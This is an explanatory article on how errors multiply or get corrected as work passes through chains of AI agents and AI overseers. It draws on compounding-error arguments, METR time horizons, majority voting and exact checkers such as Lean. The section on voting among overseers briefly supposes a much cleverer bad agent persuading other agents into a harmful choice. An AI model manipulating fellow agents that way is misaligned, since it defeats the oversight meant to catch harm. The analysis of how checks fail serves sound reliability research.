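# When errors grow and when they are corrected in chains of AI agents and AI overseers

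## What a chain of AI agents and overseers is, and how an error travels through it

Companies and research groups increasingly split a job among several AI models. One model searches for material, another summarizes it, another writes, and others review the text before a person sees it. As in a newsroom or a bank's back office, those later in the chain may catch an early mistake, or they may copy it until it looks like common knowledge.

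### Agents, pipelines and overseers

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using tools and messages. For example, a model that runs a web search, reads the results and decides what to search for next is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question from memory is not. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes this process as a loop in which the agent keeps a history of its actions and their results, uses it to pick the next action, and adds the new result to it. Apart from what the model learned in training, the agent has only this history to work with, so it cannot check a claim against a document that isn't in the history unless it uses a tool to fetch the document.

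A pipeline is a set of agents in which some receive the output of others as input. A single agent keeps all its work in one history, but agents in a pipeline have to compress their work into messages, and Kim and colleagues point out that this loses information.

An overseer is a model or a person whose job is to accept, reject or correct an agent's output. Some commercial products include one. In Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its Antigravity coding tool, named agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. An overseer can also review another overseer's verdict.

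*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined a survey with 20 case studies, found that 68% of deployed agents run fewer than 10 steps before a human has to step in. Some pipelines are longer. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, reports that the Singaporean bank DBS uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. The number of agents is somewhat uncertain, because Faridi (2026), in *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools To 1,500 Bankers*, describes agents that handle more than 70 distinct tasks, which need not mean 70 agents. Lorica also warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

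Research teams of AI agents have grown far larger. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours and that the company's researchers carried key ideas from one group of agents to another, so some messages passed through people. Two months later, Anthropic had 1,000 agents reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, according to Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

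### Four layouts

The layout of a team is the pattern of who receives whose messages. There are four basic ones.

In a chain, each agent receives the output of the agent before it. If a false claim enters at the second of five agents, the remaining three each have a chance to stop it, but each sees the claim only in the form the previous agent passed on.

In a star, a coordinator hands out subtasks and the workers report back to the coordinator alone. Because everything passes through the coordinator, it is the obvious place for a check, but a mistake it makes can also reach every worker.

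In a mesh, every agent exchanges messages with every other, so a false claim or an objection to it can reach the whole team in one round. Five agents form 10 pairs, but 1,000 would form 499,500, so very large teams tend to need another arrangement. Martin writes that Anthropic's 1,000 agents used a shared database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. As in a mesh, every agent can see what any other agent has shared, which is the property that matters most for errors.

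Isolated workers never see one another's output, and a last step merges their results. One worker's error cannot spread to another, but whether the last step removes it depends on how it merges the results. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the last step joined the outputs without comparing them. A majority vote would compare them and could reject an error that only a minority of workers made.

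Real teams mix these forms. Anthropic's had a lead and 999 helpers, as in a star, but also used the common database. Experiments also test different layouts, so a result about one may not carry over to another. Kim and colleagues tested a star, a mesh, isolated workers and a hybrid, but no chain. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, included a chain among their six designs.

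### One wrong figure and five agents

In an invented example, a city council wants a briefing on smart thermostats, and a chain of five agents prepares it. The searcher finds a paper reporting that the thermostats cut household gas use by 4% on average, and by 14% in the worst-insulated houses. The city has 100,000 homes that each spend £1,000 a year on gas, so the correct estimate of the saving is £4 million a year.

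| Agent | What it receives | What it passes on | What it would need to catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | The council's question | The passage with both figures, and a reference to the paper | The finished summary, which never comes back to it |
| Summariser | The passage | "The thermostats cut gas use by 14%", with the reference | A second look at the passage |
| Writer | The summary | A draft promising the city savings of £14 million a year | The passage or the paper |
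| Reviewer | The draft | "Figures consistent and sourced. Accept." | The passage or the paper |
| Second overseer | The reviewer's verdict | Final approval | The draft and the paper, or a record of what the reviewer opened |

The error is easiest to catch where it arises, because the summariser has both the correct source passage and its own incorrect sentence. The passage is not handed on to the next agent. The writer's arithmetic is correct (14% of £100 million is £14 million), so a reviewer who redoes the sum will confirm it. The second overseer can judge only whether the verdict looks like a proper verdict. Provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what evidence supports it, has partly survived because the draft still cites the paper, but nobody opened the paper to check.

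*From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors cascade through agent teams, distinguishes factuality errors from faithfulness errors. A factuality error contradicts the truth, as established by an outside reference. A faithfulness error contradicts the material the agent was given, or has no support in it. The summariser's sentence is both. The writer's draft is also false, but it is faithful to the summary. An overseer that compared each agent's output with that agent's input would therefore find an error at the summariser and none at the later stages.

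*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows false statements through chains of agents doing financial analysis. In its leading example, the first agent gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, and the next agent calculates "an 8.3% YoY increase" from it. With no checking, 60.7% of false claims survived to the end of the pipeline. A check at the end reduced that only to 58.4%, because the intermediate agents had changed the original number and the information needed to test it was gone. This was a harsh test, however, because the agents received their predecessor's text and no source documents. A final checker that opened the company's accounts might do much better.

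Giving the writer the passage about the thermostats would let it catch the 14%, but the writer might still miss the error. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies a single handover in isolation and reports that errors persist even when the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct them. The agent's answer moves towards the particular wrong answer it received, rather than becoming less accurate in general.

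### Made, passed on, corrected, strengthened

The summariser made a new error. The error rate per step is the chance that a step turns correct work into wrong work. The writer then passed the error on in a different form. The £14 million appears nowhere in the summary, and someone who later corrected the percentage could easily leave that figure unchanged.

If the reviewer had opened the paper and restored the 4%, that would have been a correction. The correction rate is the chance that a step turns wrong work back into correct work. Reviewers also have an error rate. A reviewer that misread the paper could replace a right figure with a wrong one, so adding a checking step can do harm even when computing time is free.

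An error can also seem better supported as agents repeat it. A result about badly insulated houses became a result about houses in general, then a budget saving, then a "sourced" figure, then an approved one. No agent after the summariser looked at any evidence. Yet the council receives a number with two approvals, and could reasonably take it more seriously than a number with none.

The finished briefing does not show which of these things happened. Yu and colleagues point out that an agent may reject, revise or adopt misleading input, and that different mixtures of adoption and correction can lead to the same final answer. A correct briefing might come from a pipeline that made no mistakes or from one that made several and repaired them, and a reader can tell which only by checking the intermediate messages.

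Error amplification means more error at the end of a pipeline than at its start, or more than a single agent would make. Studies measure it in ways that are not comparable, and Kim and colleagues use two measures in the same paper. One divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's and gives about 1.1 to 1.3. The other estimates the extra computation caused by coordination failures and ranges from about 4 to 17, so a value of 17 does not mean that a team produces 17 times as many wrong answers.

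### When two checks are really two

Suppose that 1,000 false claims reach two checkers, each of which misses 10% of false claims. The first misses 100. If the second checker's misses have nothing to do with the first's, it will miss 10% of those 100 just as it would of any others, and 10 claims get past both. That is 1% of the total, and it is the figure people usually have in mind when they add a second check. The general rule is:

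P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Two checkers that each miss 10% of false claims will together miss 1% only if their misses are unrelated. If the second checker misses 40% of the false claims that got past the first, the pair misses 4%. If it misses all of them, the pair misses 10%, and the second checker adds only false agreement, meaning that both checkers accept the same false claim.

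Checkers can miss the same errors even if neither copies the other. Suppose both read only the draft, as the reviewer of the thermostat briefing did. Of the 1,000 false claims, 900 conflict with something else in the draft and 100 misstate a source. Each checker catches all of the 900 and none of the 100. Each has a miss rate of 10% when tested alone, but the two together still miss the same 100 claims. A check is independent if its chance of missing an error does not rise when the author or an earlier checker has missed it. The second overseer in the example is not independent, because it was designed to read only the reviewer's verdict.

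Yu and colleagues show that an error can do much more harm when all the agents in a team receive it than when only one does. They ran teams built from three open Qwen models on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and planted factual errors either in the input common to all the agents or in the input of just one. Averaged over the six team designs, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error at a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. Part of the gap must arise because more agents received bad text, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of independence. But when only one agent receives the error, the team can still check it against the other agents' unaltered copies.

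The mathematics teams had a stronger safeguard because their proofs were in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step and rejects a faulty one no matter how many agents have endorsed it. There is no comparable check for a briefing on thermostats or a credit memo, where the overseer is usually another language model or a busy person.

### The question and four answers to it

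There are four positions on whether a false claim becomes more or less likely to survive to the end as a chain of agents and overseers gets longer, and on what determines this.

- Errors multiply, because every step adds its own chance of going wrong and long chains give more chances.
- Repeated checking removes errors, and does so faster than the agents make new ones.
- Later agents herd, as in what economists call an information cascade, where each has good reason to ignore its own evidence once it has seen what the others chose.
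- Repetition creates false authority, so that a claim looks better supported each time someone restates it, as happens when scientists cite one another without going back to the data.

Multiplication and correction are competing predictions of the total error. Herding and false authority are reasons a check might fail, and both can occur in one pipeline. Checkers can also have a shared blind spot, a kind of error that all of them miss, like the misstated sources in the example of two checkers that read only the draft.

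## The case that errors multiply with every step

People who expect long chains of AI work to fail usually argue that the chance of success shrinks with every step. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of turning correct work into wrong work, and no later step corrects the error. The chance that the work is still correct after two steps is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. After 50 steps it is 0.98^50, or about 36%, and after 100 steps it is about 13%.

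### LeCun's argument about single models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in 2023 about language models rather than teams of agents. Language models are "autoregressive", meaning that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and choose each based on those already written. LeCun's posts, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, define e as the chance that a token leaves the tree of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n. LeCun accepts that training can reduce e, but argues that only a model that isn't autoregressive would escape the problem. PPC Land reports that he was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025.

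Because tokens are so short, the argument is very sensitive to e. At 2% per token, half of all answers would contain an error after 34 tokens, which is a sentence or two. At 0.01%, it would take about 6,900 tokens to reach that point. Halving e only doubles the number of tokens.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether those assumptions hold for systems in which a checker guides the model. If an error model that allows recovery fits the data better, Miranda writes, the argument is "false as a model of the system we actually run". In a 2024 interview recounted in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman,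 asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth.

Independence is probably the less important of the two assumptions. If half of all tasks had a 4% error rate per step and the other half had none, the average would still be 2%, but 56% of 50-step runs would have no errors instead of 36%. Nearly all the hard tasks would still fail if they were long enough, because errors would never be corrected.

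### A half-life for agents

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is the time a human expert needs for the task, not the agent's own running time.

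Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the results. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has got. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies when things fail, calls this a constant hazard. As with a radioactive atom, each agent then has a half-life T, and its chance of finishing a task of length t is:

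P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time. Ord judged the resulting ratio of 0.25 to be within the margin of error. Under the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 99% horizon would have been less than a minute.

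Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. METR's human testers did better than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20%. Perhaps people repair more of their errors, though Ord also notes that mixing testers of different ability would produce the same pattern.

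Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had convinced Ord that the hazard falls during a task for every model tested. A falling hazard would be good news for long pipelines, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's success curves cannot support that conclusion, because they average over easy and hard tasks.

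For example, suppose that half of all tasks carry a 5% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 0.5%. The average risk starts at 2.75% per minute. After an hour, the agent has not yet failed in about 5% of the hard tasks and 74% of the easy ones, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is only about 0.8% per minute, even though no individual task has become safer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

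Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they share the same difficulty. Zhao compared such runs in METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For several leading models, the estimates suggested a rising one. That reading holds only if the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task, which was not true in Zhao's own experiments.

### How the error rate changes during a run

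Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from LeCun's assumptions and draw a hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete with probability s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate s of 50%, a model with a step accuracy of 98% can complete tasks of 34 steps. At 99% accuracy the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. On a benchmark of single steps, the last improvement would be less than one percentage point, although the model could now complete tasks ten times as long.

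They then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

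Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' chat histories so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Even with a perfect history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but the planted errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

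Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Deleting the history helped models without reasoning, while asking them to verify their answers did not completely solve the problem. Self-conditioning may therefore matter most in pipelines that use small, fast models. However, deleting the history can also remove the evidence that a later agent would need to find an error.

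Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 steps. However, the test scored only the final total, and a reasoning model may have made errors and corrected them before answering.

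Reasoning doesn't remove every effect of task length. Zhao gave two reasoning models chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. One of them, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 results right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th value, the error rate returned to the level of a short task. Dividing a job among several agents might lower the error rate per step for the same reason, if someone checks what each agent hands to the next.

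### Adding a correction rate

The (1−e)^n argument counts the runs in which nothing ever went wrong. Users mostly care whether the work is right at the end, and that also depends on the correction rate, c. Let w be the share of work that is wrong before a given step. Of this wrong work, a share 1−c stays wrong. Of the correct work, which is 1−w, a share e becomes wrong. The share of wrong work after the step is therefore:

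w′ = w(1 − c) + (1 − w)e

The share stops changing when repairs balance new errors, that is, when wc = (1 − w)e. Solving for w gives the level at which the chain settles:

w* = e / (e + c)

With e = 2% and c = 20%, this is 0.02 / 0.22, or about 9%. Each step shrinks the distance to that level by a factor of 1 − e − c, so a chain that begins with correct work has this share of wrong work after n steps:

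w(n) = w* × [1 − (1 − e − c)^n]

If c is zero, w* is 1 and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − e)^n. The multiplication argument is thus the special case in which no step ever corrects anything. With e fixed at 2%, the share of wrong work grows as follows:

| Steps | No correction (c = 0) | c = 2% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.8% | 8.3% |
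| 50 | 63.6% | 43.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 49.2% | 9.1% |

With a correction rate of 20%, still only 36% of 50-step runs avoid every error, but 91% end up right because about 55% go wrong at some point and recover. LeCun's formula correctly gives the share of error-free runs, but it greatly underestimates the share that end up right.

The same chain can also increase or reduce errors, depending on how many are in the work that enters it. At these rates, the share of work that is wrong moves towards 9%, whether it starts at 30% or at zero. An experiment that plants errors in every input will therefore tend to show that a pipeline corrects them, while one that starts with clean inputs will tend to show that the same pipeline adds them.

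A weakness of the model is that it gives every error the same chance of correction at every step, however old the error is. Suppose instead that an error has a 20% chance of correction at each of the next three steps and none after that, because the evidence is gone, as it was in the financial pipelines of *The Hallucination Snowball*. About half of all errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%) then become permanent. Correction still slows the accumulation, but after 50 steps about 40% of the work is wrong, and the share keeps rising towards 100%.

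The disagreement is therefore mainly about what determines c. An agent can correct an error only if it has evidence of the error and acts on that evidence. Herding, false authority and shared blind spots would each lower c, and voting at each step is one attempt to raise it.

### What METR's time horizons can test

AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could if errors multiplied without correction and the error rate fell only slowly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. An agent that still had Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life of 59 minutes would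 complete a 27-hour task about once in 180 million attempts.

This contradicts the practical forecast that the errors remaining after training would prevent AI from completing long tasks, but it does not refute the formula. LeCun accepted that training can lower e, and Ord's half-life model allowed for a hazard that halves with every doubling of the horizon.

The horizons cannot show whether agents now make fewer errors or recover from more of them, because METR scores the end of a task. An agent that makes ten mistakes and repairs them all counts as a success, just like an agent that makes none. Suppose that an agent makes an error with probability e in each minute of human work and repairs a share r of its errors before it finishes. Its risk of a lasting error is then e(1 − r) per minute, and its 50% horizon is roughly:

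T ≈ 0.69 / [e(1 − r)]

With e = 1% and no repairs, the horizon is 69 minutes. Cutting e to 0.1% makes it ten times longer, and so does repairing 90% of errors while e stays at 1%. In a pipeline, an agent that relies on repairs may do badly once it loses access to the original documents or can no longer run a test, whereas making fewer errors in the first place would help every later step. Zhao recommends recording whether the work is still correct at fixed checkpoints, which would show how often wrong work becomes right again.

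The horizons also fit poorly with the optimistic version of the two-rate model. With constant e and c, the success rate should level off as tasks get longer, but in METR's data it keeps falling until most attempts fail. Either some errors are permanent or longer tasks are harder at each step, and probably both are true. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that difficulty for AI hardly changes for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily outside that range, so a constant risk per human minute does not fit well.

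The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's published series in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons on real work may be much shorter. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations to METR's scale give 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's own measurements of work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's.

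A bank preparing credit memos also needs a success rate far above 50%, and nobody has measured horizons at 99% reliability. METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with flaws in well under 1% of those tasks. According to Ord, two curves that fit the existing data about equally well predict 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

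METR's November report also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no model-designed evaluation useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One possible reason is that a programmer, human or AI, can run the code and see it fail, while the designer of a bad evaluation gets no such signal. That would be a difference in c. But models are also easier to train on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so they may make more errors on judgement tasks before any correction.

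## The case that repeated checking removes errors faster than they arise

The optimistic position starts from a 1785 result about majority voting by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. If each juror independently has a better than even chance of being right, adding two more jurors always makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of error falls towards zero as the jury grows. Three independent checkers that each err 10% of the time reach a wrong majority 2.8% of the time, and five do so 0.9% of the time. But if each juror is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time, and a bigger jury is wrong even more often.

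### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In Condorcet's model, the jury votes once and the votes are counted correctly. In a pipeline, the step that combines the votes can also fail, and later steps use its result. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures from 1952, published in 1956), for machines whose parts each fail with probability ε.

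One of the examples is a memory that keeps a single bit (a yes or a no) by passing it back to itself. Each cycle flips the bit with probability ε. A wrong bit is as likely to become right as a right bit is to become wrong, so e and c in the two-rate model both equal ε. The share of wrong bits therefore settles at e/(e + c), or one half, and by then the memory contains no information about what it originally stored.

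Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of the machine and take the majority of their outputs. Let η be the chance that any one copy is wrong, and suppose that the copies err independently. At least two of the three are then wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The part that takes the majority can itself fail, so its output is wrong with probability:

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the machine repeats this at every stage and ε is below 1/6, the error level settles at a fixed point under one half, however many stages follow. If ε is 1/6 or above, the error level drifts to one half and the information disappears.

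When the copies are almost evenly split, a majority vote of three makes the right answer's lead one and a half times as large. For example, if 49% of inputs are wrong, the vote is wrong 48.5% of the time. Noise in the voting part then multiplies the lead by 1 − 2ε. The two effects cancel when 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) = 1, which gives ε = 1/6.

| Noise per relay (ε) | Share wrong after 10 relays in single file | Long-run share wrong with a majority of three at each stage |
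|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.8% | 2.1% |
| 8% | 41.3% | 10.7% |
| 16% | 48.9% | 37.9% |
| 17% | 49.2% | 50% |

Von Neumann's argument for 1/6 was heuristic, and the construction he proved to work needed ε, the error rate of each component, to be below 0.73%. That construction also roughly tripled the number of parts for every extra stage, so a machine 160 stages deep would have needed about 2 × 10^76 times as many parts. A better design, which carried each bit on a bundle of wires, still needed about 20,000 wires per bundle.

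Hajek and Weller later proved that no circuit in which each part feeds only one other part can compute reliably if its three-input parts fail one time in six or more (recounted in Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018, *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*). Makur and colleagues found the same threshold in a model that more closely resembles a team passing messages. One bit starts at a single source and travels through layers of relays. Each relay reads three randomly chosen relays in the previous layer, over links that each flip the bit with some probability, and passes on the majority. If that probability is below 1/6, the bit survives to any depth. Above 1/6, it is lost unless the layers grow exponentially wide.

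"Survives" here means only that someone who reads the last layer can do better than a coin toss. The layers also have to widen in proportion to the logarithm of the depth, because in a layer of fixed width the noise will eventually overwhelm every relay at once. Going from a thousand layers to a million only doubles the required width. The threshold rises when each relay reads more inputs, reaching about 23% with five. In *Broadcasting in random recursive DAGs*, Briend, Devroye and Lugosi (2023) found a similar threshold in networks that grow one node at a time, where each new node takes the majority of several randomly chosen earlier nodes.

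The thermostat pipeline could not benefit from any of this because it had only one agent at each stage. The writer received one summary and had nothing to compare it with. Having three summarisers each read the passage might have let the writer reject the 14% figure by majority, provided they did not all misread the passage the same way.

Von Neumann knew about that condition. His bundle design shuffled the wires between stages, because otherwise a part could keep receiving its own earlier mistakes, and "errors tend to be amplified instead of canceled out". He also called it unrealistic to assume that a part is equally likely to fail whatever its inputs and history.

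### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting at every step to language models. They tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had managed five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, before their success rate fell to zero.

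The system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate agent. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested became less accurate when their history was full of mistakes. This cannot happen to a MAKER agent because it does not see the earlier history.

MAKER has several agents answer the same question separately, counts identical answers as votes, and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. That answer becomes the input to the next step. MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues chose not to repair such responses because they had noticed that a model that writes too much or breaks the format has often made a reasoning error too.

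To calculate the chance of success, suppose that each sample is right with probability p, and that all wrong samples give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. The lead of the right answer goes up by one with every right sample and down by one with every wrong one, and the vote ends when it reaches k or −k. This is the classic problem of the gambler's ruin. The right answer wins with probability p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k], and the chance of getting all s steps right is:

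P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

At a step accuracy of 99%, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. For the 1,048,575 moves of the puzzle, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Average samples per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

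Raising the required lead, k, by one takes about one more sample per step and makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer. The same model can therefore do a task 99 times as long if k goes up by one, whereas without voting the longer task would need a model that errs 99 times less often. The k that a task requires thus grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, and set k to 3. When its answers were short, the model erred on the order of once in a thousand steps. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. A single run can't confirm the 99.9% figure, but a lone agent with the same error rate would have had almost no chance of finishing without an error.

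### How far the assumptions hold

The formula treats repeated samples of the same model as independent. In a preliminary test, GPT-4.1 mini answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. This shows that most errors did not repeat. But at an error rate of one in a thousand steps, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the test could easily miss a few unusually hard steps.

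In the full run by Meyerson and colleagues, the first two votes were both wrong on some steps. If all steps had been equally hard, this would have happened on one or two steps at most. It happened on many more when the researchers counted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the number.

One step took 18 votes. On one peg, disk 14 was at the bottom and disk 2 was at the top. Some agents mistook disk 14 for the top disk and proposed moving disk 13 onto that peg, which is illegal. They agreed on this move but wrote down the resulting position in two different ways, so MAKER split their votes between two answers. The right answer won, and further samples confirmed that it was the most common.

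If the illegal move had been more common than the right one, voting would have made things worse. When each sample has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong samples agree, a vote with k = 3 picks the right answer 23% of the time, and raising k to 4 lowers that to 16%. With k = 3, one such step among the million would limit the chance of a perfect run to 23%, however accurate the model was on the other steps. More votes remove random errors, but they also make a wrong answer more likely to win if the model usually gives it. Voting among different models would have the same problem if they tended to make the same mistake.

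The prompt also told every agent which strategy to follow, and the division of the puzzle into single moves was obvious. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program could solve it. They chose it to study how well agents carry out a plan, separately from whether they can find one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the agents also had to divide up the problem themselves and vote on the divisions. With enough votes, they solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

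A briefing for a city council is much harder to treat this way. Nobody can list its steps in advance. Two good summaries of a passage rarely match word for word, so something has to judge whether they agree, and that judge may err. If a model usually picks the 14% because it is the more striking figure, asking it ten times will produce a large majority for 14%.

### Voting among overseers

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed a similar use of redundancy for AI overseers. He wanted to combine many calls to a weak agent into a slower but more capable agent, which could then oversee the training of its successor. The combined agent is less reliable than the individual calls, because if each of ten calls has a 1% chance of failing and one failure spoils the result, the combined agent fails almost 10% of the time. Repeating the construction would soon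 make failure nearly certain, so Christiano paired it with reliability amplification, a procedure that gives up some capability to make failure rarer.

In the simplest form of the procedure, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of being bad, two or more are bad only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time, and the outcome then depends on whether the two good agents can recognise a good proposal. If they can, they outvote the bad agent. If they can't, the procedure picks the bad proposal a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to about 1%.

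Recognising good answers is a serious difficulty because a decision, unlike a move in the Towers of Hanoi, may have many of them. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks at random. Two agents will rarely agree, and if they cannot recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. In long plans, the agents must also agree on the reasoning behind each action, or the others cannot take over when one fails.

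The scheme also assumes that the agents are about equally capable. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the other two could persuade them to make a harmful choice without recognizing the harm. Discussion may also make the votes less independent, which experiments on debate between models can test. If most agents would fail on a particular question, the vote will usually fail too. Christiano treated that as a separate problem, called security amplification.

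### Checkers that do not accept wrong answers

Voting makes it less likely that a wrong answer gets through. An exact checker, such as Lean for mathematical proofs, lets none through, so it works even when the agents are very unreliable. Suppose only 1% of a team's attempted proofs are correct. With an exact checker, the team needs about 100 attempts to get a proof accepted, and that proof will be correct. If the checker instead accepts 1% of wrong proofs, an error rate that would seem excellent in most settings, then out of 10,000 attempts it will accept 100 correct proofs and 99 wrong ones.

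This is why computer-checked proof suits very large teams, such as the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI fully formalized its results in Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, held back one result because its Lean check had not finished.

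In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed within a day that it was correct.

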